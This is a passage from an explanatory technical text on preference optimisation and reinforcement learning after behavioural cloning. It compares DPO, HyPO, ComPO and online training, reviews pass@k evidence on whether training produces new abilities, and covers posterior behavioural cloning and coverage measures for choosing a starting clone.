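Song and colleagues prove that DPO falls short of the best policy by at most about C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of its implicit reward on the clone's responses. The shortfall includes the KL penalty. The same formula holds for online reinforcement learning on a reward model, with the local bound in place of C. If C is 100 and the typical error (√ε) is 0.01, DPO could fall short by about 1. With a local bound of 5 and the same error, reinforcement learning would fall short by at most about 0.05.

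They also show that without global coverage, DPO has no guarantee. In the first shoe example, the clone gives only a direct answer and a vague one. At β = 0.5, the best policy gives them 65% and 35% of the time. Another policy could give each of them half as often and, the remaining 50% of the time, promise a refund that the shop doesn't offer. The ratio between the probabilities of the direct and vague answers would be the same, so the DPO loss on any comparison between them would be too. But the clone never makes the false promise, so this policy's KL divergence from the clone would be infinite.

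Song and colleagues assume that the implicit rewards are nearly right in absolute terms, not just relative to each other, which makes their argument harder to establish. Halving a response's probability lowers its implicit reward by β log 2, which is 0.35 at β = 0.5 and 0.07 at β = 0.1. So at β = 0.1, half of the policy's answers could be false promises while the implicit rewards of the other two answers were off by only 0.07.

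An online method would detect this, because it measures KL on the new policy's own answers. DPO is derived from an objective with a KL penalty, but its loss doesn't enforce that penalty on anything outside the fixed set of comparisons.

The proof shows that a fixed set of comparisons allows such a policy, not that DPO training will find it. With a real language model, the KL would be large instead of infinite. The guarantee for online training also has a weakness. It covers policies up to 2R/β nats from the reference, where R is the largest reward, positive or negative, that the reward model can give. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this distance is 20 nats, enough for a policy to always give a response that the clone gives once in 485 million times. The local bound may then be enormous too. (A χ² penalty, which grows with the ratio itself instead of its logarithm, restrains such responses more strongly.)

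### Adding samples without labels

The counterexample suggests adding a KL penalty, which requires samples from the new policy but no judgements of them. Song and colleagues' hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) trains on the fixed comparisons with the usual DPO loss. At each step it also generates a few responses from the current policy and uses them to penalise the KL to the reference. It needs neither a reward model nor new labels.

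They tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three runs for each setting.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL to the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO gave better summaries than DPO while staying closer to the clone, so at least some of DPO's movement away from the clone was useless or harmful. When only the last four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct were trained, DPO lowered the average score on a conversation test from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare answers with those of a fixed baseline model, the length-adjusted win rate was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO.

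HyPO's summaries still won less often than PPO's, so controlling the KL doesn't explain the whole advantage of online training. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit reward.

*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* applies the same idea to newer models. Its method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely. It then updates the layer in the direction these checks indicate. An online version generates unlabelled responses and takes smaller steps when these have drifted too far from the reference.

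For Qwen3 4B, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate was 15.3% after DPO, 16.2% after adding ComPO and 17.4% with the online version. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 38.3%, 40.0% and 42.1%. Reusing batches that had produced useful updates added another 0.5 to 1.1 points. The paper also proves a guarantee based on local coverage, but only for a version that rejects any step beyond a fixed KL distance. The version in the experiments has no such limit, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it.

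### How much a fixed set achieves in practice

HyPO and online ComPO still learn what people prefer from a fixed set of comparisons. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) calculate what new comparisons would add. They also use a local measure of coverage, but centre it on the best policy instead of the clone. Their measure, C, compares the variety of the best policy's responses with that of the sampled responses, in the features that affect reward.

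If all the comparisons come from the clone, reaching an error of ε takes at least about C/ε² of them in the worst case. If DPO instead collects a new batch from its latest policy in each round, it needs about C log(R/ε) or R²/ε² comparisons, whichever is larger, where R limits how far the policy's parameters can move. With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 3,900 comparisons instead of 100,000, ignoring constants. New batches help because each round brings the policy closer to the best one, so its samples give more information about the differences that still matter. Both approaches need about C comparisons before they learn much.

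Kim and colleagues also show that a well-chosen fixed set of responses can avoid most of this problem. They draw half the responses from the policy and select the other half in advance to cover every relevant feature. Their bound then no longer depends on how well the clone covers the best policy, and two rounds of training are enough. However, this method requires knowing the relevant features, and nobody knows them for open-ended conversation.

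In experiments, fixed comparisons typically produce a substantial part of the possible improvement. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO on responses generated once, before training, with DPO on responses generated during training. Kim and colleagues made a similar comparison. In both studies, automatic systems judged the responses.

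| Study and test | Before DPO | DPO on fixed responses | DPO on fresh responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, AlpacaEval | 32.0 | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, AlpacaEval | 27.3 | 53.2 | 83.1 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, mathematics | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.9 |

The fixed responses gave 69%, 46% and 55% of the improvement that fresh ones did. For the mathematics result, the researchers updated the model that generated the responses only every 100 training steps, so the responses didn't have to be very fresh. They also updated the reference policy in some runs, which may explain part of the difference. All three comparisons started from 8-billion-parameter Llama models released in 2024, and larger models may behave differently.

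Changing the training method may help less than changing the data. *Humanline* (2025) cites earlier work in which PPO, restricted to a static dataset and an unchanging reference, performed about as well as offline DPO. This suggests that the fixed data is a major part of the limit, not just the DPO loss.

Training on fixed comparisons can also improve a policy more than online training does. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM 9B and tested it on Danish tasks. Offline DPO improved the average score by about 0.6 points within 200 steps and kept the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. *CroCo* attributes the difference to biases in the reward model. Offline training used the reward model once, to label a fixed set of responses, whereas online training gave the policy repeated chances to exploit whatever the reward model overrated.

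## Can training on fresh samples go beyond the clone?

DPO on fresh responses improved models more than DPO on a fixed set, but researchers disagree about how much training on fresh responses can improve a policy. They disagree partly because they use "going beyond the clone" for three different claims.

The most modest claim is that the trained policy beats the demonstrators' average, which is easy when the demonstrations vary in quality. In the example with four answers, the clone copies staff whose answers score 0.32 on average. A policy that always gave instructions for returning the shoes would score 3, using only what the staff had already written.

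A stronger claim is that training makes rare behaviour common. In that example, the best policy at β = 0.5 gives the answer with instructions 59% of the time, up from 1%.

The boldest claim is that training leads to new behaviour, which the starting policy would practically never produce. Language models give nearly every text some probability, so "practically never" needs a set number of tries, such as not once in 1,000.

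OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, so trained systems can outdo the people whose work they learned from. But a search has to find a proof only once, so a very large one may succeed even if training did little to make that proof more likely. To show that training produced this ability, someone would have to run the same search with the starting model and see it fail.

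### Response coverage and best-of-N

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure how readily a policy produces a best response. For a prompt x, let π(best responses | x) be the total probability that the policy gives to the responses with the highest reward. The response coverage is

C = E[ 1 / π(best responses | x) ],

where E averages over prompts. If a policy gives a best response one time in 100, it needs 100 samples on average to produce one. C therefore counts samples, and a smaller C is better. Density-ratio coverage puts a bound on every response, whereas response coverage depends only on the best ones.

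A single hard prompt can dominate the average. If a policy succeeds half the time on one prompt and once in a million tries on another, C is about 500,000.

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to benefit from good coverage, and it requires no training. It draws N responses from a policy and returns the one with the highest reward, so it fails only if none of the N is a best response. If each sample is a best response with probability p, the failure probability is (1 − p)^N, which is less than 1/(pN). The average of 1/p over prompts is C, so best-of-N fails at most C/N of the time. To keep the failure rate below ε, C/ε samples per prompt are enough.

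With a C of 100, for example, 2,000 samples per prompt guarantee a failure rate of at most 5%. If the policy had a 1% chance of success on every prompt, 299 samples would be enough. If it always succeeded on 90% of prompts and had a 0.1% chance on the rest, C would again be about 100, but reaching 5% would take about 700 samples.

Best-of-N is a standard for judging training, which should also find good policies with a number of samples that depends on C. However, best-of-N always samples from the starting policy, while training samples from a policy that changes. Huang and colleagues show that the changing policy's coverage can worsen even as its average reward rises.

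### Why rare successes give almost no signal

Suppose an automatic check gives reward 1 to a correct solution and 0 to anything else, and the clone solves a problem once in a million tries. A batch of 16 samples contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^16, or about 1.6 in 100,000. Even a thousand such batches would contain no success 98% of the time.

When every sample fails, the reward gives the policy no learning signal. GRPO scores each sample by subtracting the batch's average reward from the sample's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If one of 16 samples succeeds, the success scores +3.9 and each failure scores −0.26, so the update strongly favours the success. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the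 problems a model most needs to learn from are the ones that produce these all-failure batches.

Training only on such a problem will therefore almost never find the solution, even if the formula for the best policy strongly favours it. Progress on other problems may help, since the same network handles them all.

### Giving the starting model more tries

Researchers can distinguish new behaviour from rare behaviour by giving the starting model many tries at each problem. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. A policy that solves a problem on 2% of tries has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. Training that only makes rare solutions common should therefore raise pass@1 a lot and pass@256 very little.

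Training can even lower pass@256. Suppose the starting model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 3%, and training changes these figures to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 16.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared Qwen and Llama models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The trained models did better with one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries, the starting models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 tries. On hard competition problems, the starting model could solve almost everything that the trained one could.

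A model given many tries may reach the right answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on problems the starting model rarely solved. It had solved 25 grade-school problems with a success rate below 5%. For 24 of them, at least one solution had sound reasoning.

In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell steadily. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower, so it didn't prevent the loss of breadth.

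One model, which had cloned the written reasoning of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, did beat its starting point at every number of tries. In this comparison, cloning a better demonstrator added abilities, but reinforcement learning did not.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given up to 64 tries at each problem, the starting model solved 78% of them within eight tries and all 29 within 64. Its average success rate was 23.5% per try, so most of these solutions weren't rare. The model had originally failed because it always chose the most likely next token, which gave it only one attempt.

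In another small Qwen model, much of the early improvement came from putting the answer in the required format. Accuracy regardless of formatting eventually rose from 30% to 41%, after the researchers restarted training and continued for 2,000 steps. Du and colleagues regard this as a modest but real gain in reasoning. However, this was accuracy with one try, so the gain could still come from making rare solutions common.

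Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All started from models that had already learned to write out long reasoning through distillation from stronger models. This makes them closer to cloned policies than most of the models Yue and colleagues studied.

Yang took each trained model's score on problems that its starting model got wrong in all eight tries, then subtracted the starting model's score on problems that the trained model got wrong in all eight tries. The difference was at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Most of the improvement came from the trained models finishing within the length limit or getting familiar kinds of solution right more often.

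A model can easily miss a solution in eight tries, so Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After the check, only five still counted as solved by the trained model alone. Starting models solved at least 87 of the others when given more tries, and some of the rest had been counted because of differences in grading.

A smaller test, *What Broke & Why* (2026), had a similar result. With 64 tries at 30 problems, the starting model solved 20 and the trained one 19. The team cancelled a planned longer run, though 30 problems are too few to settle the general question.

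### When training does reach something new

Training may be more able to go beyond the clone on tasks with several steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a search tool and asked it questions such as what nationality a film's director is. The model must find the director's name before it can search for the person, so it needs two searches in the same try, however many tries it gets. They therefore used a measure called PASS@(k, T), where k is the number of tries and T is the number of rounds of tool use allowed in each.

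One copy of the model learned through reinforcement learning on 200 problems, and another learned by cloning expert solutions to the same problems. The table shows how many of 100 test problems each model solved at least once in 64 tries. When a model had the tool, it could use it for up to five rounds.

| Test problems | Starting model | Trained by cloning | Trained by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
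| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

On the dependent searches, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved five problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. With a single try, the trained model did slightly worse than the starting model (33.5% against 36.3%), and it did better only with more tries. Yue and colleagues found the reverse, with the trained model ahead on a single try and behind when both models had many.

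Gaining five problems and losing one is weak evidence, though. On the mathematics problems, which the training didn't include, the model gained three and lost three, presumably by chance. There is stronger evidence of a difference from cloning. On the dependent searches, the reinforcement-learning model solved nine problems that the cloned model didn't, and missed only one that the cloned model solved. Cloning also made the searches much less varied. In 64 tries at a problem, the cloned model used about 15 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 after reinforcement learning.

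Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do, but they describe the mechanism as a reweighting of strategies it already had. Both can be true because the probabilities of successive steps multiply. If a solution takes five steps and the policy gets each one right 5% of the time, the whole solution appears about three times in 10 million. If training raises the chance at each step to 60%, the solution appears 8% of the time, which makes it new for practical purposes even though none of its steps are.

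The policy still has to succeed on some training problems to improve its odds at each step. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tested this with small models that had first learned known skills through supervised training, a starting point closer to a clone than those in the other experiments. One skill rotates a string of five digits, so 48213 becomes 82134. The other adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry, so 82134 becomes 12134. Each test problem required a chain of two to four operations that included both skills. All the clones in the table could perform each operation nearly perfectly, but they had seen different numbers of worked chains before the same reinforcement learning began.

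| Clone | Worked chains seen | Pass@1, before and after | Pass@64, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6% → 45% | 18% → 48% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75% → 99% | 89% → 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% → 48% | 0% → 50% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 55% → 98% | 63% → 99% |

Without any worked chains, the Qwen clone never produced a complete solution, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce. With a hundred worked chains, the clone occasionally succeeded. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, so the model solved problems that the clone hadn't solved in 64 tries.

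The Gemma clone failed in all 9,600 attempts at the test problems, yet after training it solved nearly half of them on the first try. Before training, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, and Qu found that what it learned from such rare successes carried over to the test problems. This is new behaviour in the practical sense, though on a small scale. Whether training can lead the model to a solution depends on all the training problems, not just the problem of interest.

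The mix of training problems also affects the result. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, found that training on a mixture of easy and hard problems mostly improved performance on the easy ones. Training only on hard problems let a model solve more problems, but prolonged training made it forget easy ones. Pass@k averages over gains and losses, so this forgetting can hide progress in subjects that a model already knows well. Nguyen and colleagues offer this as a reason for the conflicting findings. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that ProRL, a method that trains for unusually long, kept expanding what models could solve on some difficult coding tasks but levelled off on others.

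### Bringing unreachable problems within reach

If the policy never succeeds on a problem, a developer can show it some solutions. Cai and colleagues sampled a model up to 256 times on each training problem, then picked ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 tries and ten that it didn't solve at all. They trained the model to clone a teacher model's solutions to these 20 problems, then ran reinforcement learning on a larger set. They did three rounds of this, so each model saw only about 60 written solutions.

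Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of the 538 test problems that the starting models failed to solve in 256 tries, 226 became solvable. For three of the five models, these counts don't match the paper's benchmark scores. For the two models whose counts do match, 129 of 331 previously unsolved problems became solvable.

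Plain reinforcement learning wasn't always worse. With Qwen3-8B, it raised pass@256 on the AIME 2025 competition from 12% to 37%, while the version with a teacher reached 33%. The average result therefore doesn't rule out that training without a teacher can expand what a model can solve.

Adding a hint to the prompt can also work. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 problems that a policy had never solved and added an easier, related problem to each prompt. The policy then solved 78 of them at least once, with an average accuracy of 46.9%. It could evidently do much of the work but rarely found how to start. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) describes a similar problem in trained policies, which no longer begin alternative solutions that they could still complete.

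### What carries over to preferences

All of these experiments used verifiable rewards, and many of the starting models weren't pure clones. The mathematics runs that Yue and colleagues examined began with pretrained models, and the agents began with an instruction-tuned model. Even after cloning, a language model retains much of its pretraining, so it may occasionally give a good answer that no demonstrator wrote. A robot policy trained from scratch on demonstrations has no pretraining to draw on, so its coverage of anything the demonstrators didn't do is likely to be much worse.

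The same sampling limit applies to preferences. Judges can compare only the answers they see, and they will almost never see one that appears once in a million samples.

An advantage of comparisons over a check for success is that a judge can still pick the best of 16 mediocre answers, whereas 16 failed proofs all score zero. Suppose the ideal answer to a customer has six useful details, and the clone includes each one independently 10% of the time. All six appear together once in a million samples, as rarely as the solution in the earlier example. But 86% of batches of 16 contain an answer with at least two details, which judges will prefer to those with fewer. Once training has raised the chance of each detail to 50%, 22% of batches contain a complete answer.

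The simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons is a real example of this. Christiano and colleagues started it with random movements, which would practically never produce a backflip. Preference training can therefore reach new behaviour when quality improves in small steps that judges can recognise. Without such steps, it gets stuck, much as training with a success check does. Training on comparisons alone made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge, and the simulated spacecraft that learned to hover never produced a landing for its judge to see.

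The backflipping robot also had no reference policy to constrain its training. With a KL penalty, making a rare answer more likely in small steps doesn't reduce the penalty, because it depends only on how far the policy ends up from the clone.

Learned rewards are also much less reliable than automatic checks at identifying rare successes. If a reward model wrongly gives top marks to one bad answer in 10,000, and real successes occur once in a million samples, there will be about 100 top-scoring bad answers for every good one. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning will then both favour the bad ones. A proof checker makes practically no such mistakes, so it lets developers search much further from the starting policy than a reward model does.

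## Which cloned policy is the best starting point?

Developers usually have several clones to choose from, trained on different data or for different lengths of time. A clone with a lower average reward can be the better starting point because it can have more room to improve. Suppose a vague answer to a customer has a reward of 0, a direct answer 1 and an answer with instructions 3. One clone always gives the direct answer, so its average reward is 1. Another gives a vague answer 60% of the time, a direct one 30% and one with instructions 10%, for an average of 0.6. Preference training can't change the first clone, because it gives every other answer zero probability. At β = 0.5, the best policy for the second clone gives instructions 93% of the time and has an average reward of 2.86.

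### Actions the clone never takes

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, describe a minimum that a clone should meet before anyone tries to improve it. They call it demonstrator action coverage. A clone has this coverage with parameter γ, a number above 0, if in every situation s and for every action a

π(a | s) ≥ γ × π_demo(a | s),

where π_demo is the demonstrator's policy. If γ is 0.1, the clone takes each of the demonstrator's actions at least a tenth as often as the demonstrator does, so finding any of them takes at most ten times as many samples. If the clone never takes some action that the demonstrator sometimes takes, no γ above 0 will work.

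Ordinary cloning can easily fail this test. Suppose a robot's demonstrator usually grips a cup by the rim but uses the handle 10% of the time. The chance that five demonstrations all show the rim grip is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If they do, a clone that copies the observed proportions never uses the handle. If the rim grip works half the time and the handle grip always works, the demonstrator succeeds 55% of the time and the clone 50%. Few developers would notice that gap. But because the clone never tries the handle, training on its own attempts can't raise its success rate, even though always using the handle would raise it to 100%.

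Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this can happen with larger datasets too. They construct two tasks in which, at least half the time, a policy cloned from T demonstrations never takes an action it needs to come within about 1/(20T) of the demonstrator's reward. A learner can't tell from the clone's runs which of the two tasks it faces, so however many runs it collects, its final policy can earn 0.5 less than the best one, where the maximum reward per step is 1.

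### Modelling uncertainty about the demonstrator

Their remedy, posterior behavioural cloning, treats the demonstrator's habits as unknown. It starts from a uniform prior, under which every set of habits is equally likely, and updates it on the demonstrations. The posterior mean is the average of all possible habits, weighted by how well each fits the data. When there are A possible actions, it gives an action the probability

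(times the action appears + 1) / (visits to the situation + A).

For the handle grip, which appears in none of five visits, the estimate is (0 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 1/7. The table compares this estimate with ordinary cloning for other amounts of data.

| Visits | Times the handle appears | Ordinary clone | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.143 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.286 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.100 | 0.115 |
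| 500 | 50 | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

The two nearly agree when there is plenty of data, but with little data the posterior mean keeps both grips available, even if the demonstrator would never use one of them.

Wagenmaker and colleagues recommend a more cautious policy than the posterior mean. It mixes the posterior mean, with weight α, into the ordinary clone. Here α is 1 divided by the largest of the number of actions A, the number of steps H, and log(HT), where T is the number of demonstrations. In a one-step task with two actions and five demonstrations, α is 1/2, so the handle grip has probability 1/14 instead of 1/7. In a ten-step task, its probability is about 1/70.

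This mixture has the same finite-data guarantee on reward as ordinary cloning, up to a constant. It needs about A + H times as many samples as the demonstrator to find an action that the demonstrator rarely takes. No method with the same reward guarantee can reduce that factor much below A.

Adding random actions to an ordinary clone would also make every action possible, but it would hurt performance more. Suppose a task has 100 steps, with two possible actions at each. At 99 of the steps, the situation appears in 1,000 demonstrations, the demonstrator always took the same action, and the other action ruins the run. At the remaining step, the robot sometimes meets a situation that appears only five times in the data, never with the action it needs.

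To get through the familiar steps 90% of the time, the robot can choose wrongly at each step only about 0.1% of the time. Random mixing applies the same rate everywhere, so the robot would try the missing action about once in every 1,000 encounters with the unusual situation. The posterior mean gives the wrong action a probability of 1/1,002 at the familiar steps, so the robot gets through them about as often, but it tries the missing action once in seven encounters. Wagenmaker and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of samples random mixing needs grows almost in proportion to the number of demonstrations. A clone trained on more data is more accurate, so each random action lowers its performance more.

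A wider clone should also make a better reference policy, although the theory covers only sampling. A policy that uses the handle 90% of the time has infinite KL divergence from the ordinary clone, which never uses it, but a divergence of only 1.4 nats from a clone that uses it one time in seven.

The counting formula wouldn't suit a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a token that appeared in all five demonstrations of a situation would get a probability of about 0.01%, and tokens that nobody used would get the rest. The recommended mixture avoids this by giving the posterior a weight of at most 1/50,000, but then the mixture barely differs from the ordinary clone. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave language models to future work.

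### Robots in simulation and in the laboratory

Robot movements are continuous, so counting doesn't work for them either. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train many networks, each on a different random resampling of the demonstrations. Where the networks predict different movements, the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain. The researchers then train the final policy on the demonstrated movements plus random noise, with more noise where the predictions differ more.

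They tested several ways of improving the resulting clones, all with a reward based on success or failure. In one, a form of best-of-N, the clone attempted each task 2,000 times, and a second network learned from the results to predict which movements lead to success. At each step, the robot then sampled several movements from the clone and made the one with the highest predicted value. The table gives success rates in per cent for three single tasks and for a set of 16 kitchen tasks that one policy learned from camera images.

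| Task | Ordinary clone, before → after | Clone with uniform noise, before → after | Posterior clone, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 71.0 → 68.1 | 68.0 → 76.1 | 69.7 → 81.3 |
| Can | 43.1 → 76.9 | 42.3 → 82.4 | 44.7 → 84.5 |
| Square | 17.9 → 54.4 | 17.8 → 54.2 | 18.1 → 56.8 |
| 16 kitchen tasks | 22.2 → 36.3 | 20.9 → 47.6 | 23.5 → 63.4 |

The clones were almost equally good before improvement. On the kitchen tasks, the posterior clone then gained 40 points and the ordinary one 14. Its advantage on Square was within the margin of error. With two methods that use reinforcement learning, the posterior clone needed about half as many samples as the ordinary one to reach 75% success on some of the single tasks.

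On a real robot arm, the researchers cloned ten human demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot, then used 100 attempts per task to improve the clones. Success at this task rose from 3 to 5 out of 20 for the ordinary clone, and from 7 to 13 for the posterior clone. On a new task, picking up a banana, the ordinary clone went from 2 to 10 and the posterior clone from 4 to 16. These comparisons are rough because each figure comes from only 20 attempts, but they agree with the simulations.

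A wider clone could help by collecting more informative attempts or by offering better movements to choose from. To separate these effects, the researchers used one clone to collect the attempts on Lift and another to supply the movements. When the ordinary clone collected the attempts and the posterior clone supplied the movements, success was 82.7%, about the same as using the posterior clone for both. With the roles reversed, success was only 29.4%. In this test, all the benefit came from the better movements.

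### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

Language models give nearly every token some probability, so a poor starting point is harder to recognise. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They cloned written solutions to mathematics problems, then applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They set the KL penalty to zero, so the clone was the starting point but not the reference policy.

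For clones of Llama 3 8B, accuracy before reinforcement learning explained 43% of the variation in accuracy afterwards (R² = 0.43). Better clones tended to lead to better final models, but the best clone often did not lead to the best final model.

Repeating the same examples was one reason better clones led to worse final models. Eight passes over the data produced a better clone than two passes but a visibly worse final model. On one test, clones trained on varied examples without repetition started 5% behind clones trained on repeated ones and finished 5.94% ahead. Some repetition still helped, since for the same amount of computing, two passes over half of the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

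Choosing short examples was another cause. The shortest solutions resemble what the model already writes, so clones learned them quickly and scored well early. But these clones ended up significantly worse than clones trained on a random selection. With Qwen3 4B, some clones scored far above the original model, but reinforcement learning from them gave worse results than reinforcement learning without any cloning.

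Kang and colleagues looked for better predictors of final accuracy. One was the clone's loss on held-out demonstrations, which is the average negative log-probability it gives to solutions it hasn't trained on. This loss can rise while accuracy is still improving, because a clone that has memorised its examples gives more probability to the steps it has seen and less to other valid ones. The other predictor was the clone's pass@64. The table shows the R² when they fitted a line to half of the clones and used it to predict results for the rest.

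| What varied between clones | Model | Accuracy | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.58 | – | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.73 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss isn't comparable between clones trained on different datasets, because each dataset has its own held-out examples and some are harder to predict than others. Each row covers only 10 to 17 clones, so the exact figures are uncertain, especially for Mistral in the second row.

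Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, found that ranking clones by pass@k with a large k also didn't always predict the order of the final models. They used 19 clones to compare ways of weighting the tokens in the cloning objective, again with verifiable rewards, but for logic puzzles. For one small Qwen model, the weighting that produced the best clone led to the worst final model.

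### Why cloning usually keeps rare answers within reach

Reinforcement learning from clones often works well, even though a clone can omit actions altogether. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer an explanation. They use a measure called the coverage profile:

Cov_N = the probability that π_demo(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N,

where y is a response that the demonstrator writes to a random prompt x. It is the share of the demonstrator's responses that the clone gives at most 1/N as often as the demonstrator does, so a smaller value is better. Best-of-N with about N samples falls short of the demonstrator by roughly this share. The guarantee extends to any task on which the demonstrator succeeds reasonably often.

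Cross-entropy, the usual measure of a clone's quality, is the held-out loss summed over a whole response. Apart from a constant, it equals KL(demonstrator || clone), the average logarithm of the same ratio. A few responses to which the clone assigns far too little probability can raise this average substantially, whereas the coverage profile only counts them.

Suppose a clone assigns about the right probability to 99% of the demonstrator's answers, but a probability e¹⁰⁰⁰ times too small to the other 1%. The KL divergence is then about 10 nats. Chen, Huang and colleagues show that a rule based on KL alone would require about e^(KL/ε) samples to keep the failure rate below ε, which is e¹⁰⁰⁰ samples for a rate of 1%. But a handful of samples would be enough to cover everything except the missing 1%. Errors like these become more extreme in longer answers, because log-ratios add up over tokens.

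The coverage profile can improve faster than cross-entropy because of how cloning selects a policy. Suppose there are 10,000 demonstrations, and one candidate policy gives 5% of them less than a thousandth of the probability that the demonstrator does. Each of those 500 demonstrations adds at least log 1,000, or 6.9, to the candidate's cloning loss relative to the demonstrator's, for a total of about 3,450. To be selected, the candidate would have to make up about that much by fitting the other demonstrations better than the demonstrator's policy does, which it could only do by matching chance patterns in the data. With a million candidates, the gain available from chance is of the order of log 1,000,000, or about 14, so cloning will not select this candidate.

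The argument counts the misses without measuring how bad they are. The bound doesn't depend directly on the length of the response, and part of it shrinks as N grows, because each miss then counts more heavily against the candidate. The bound assumes that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates and that training finds the best one. With ordinary gradient descent in a single pass, the dependence on length can return.

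In experiments on finding paths through graphs, cross-entropy rose in proportion to the length of the answer, while the coverage profile settled at the same level for every length. As training continued, cross-entropy kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse. In those cases, a developer who used held-out loss to decide when to stop, which worked well for Kang and colleagues, would have trained for too long.

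Chen, Huang and colleagues therefore suggest a tournament between saved versions of the clone. One version beats another on a held-out demonstration if it gives that demonstration at least N times as much probability. For each version, the developer finds the largest share of demonstrations on which any single rival beats it, then chooses the version with the smallest such share. With two versions, if B beats A on 8% of demonstrations and A beats B on 1%, the developer should choose B. On the graph task, the tournament picked better versions for best-of-N than cross-entropy did.

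These results are consistent with the example of the robot that never learned to use the handle, because the two theories measure different things. The robot's clone omits an action that the demonstrator takes 10% of the time, so its coverage profile is 0.1 at every N, meaning that it covers 90% of the demonstrator's behaviour. Demonstrator action coverage is assessed separately for each action, so the clone fails completely because it omits one.

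Which measure matters depends on how the missing action compares with the others. If it is no better, losing it does little harm. If it is the only one that works, the demonstrator succeeds 10% of the time. Chen, Huang and colleagues' guarantee then bounds the failure rate at ten times the coverage profile, which is 100% here and so rules nothing out. More data solves the problem, because with 29 observations instead of five, the chance of never seeing the handle grip falls below 5%.

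### Learning less from implausible tokens

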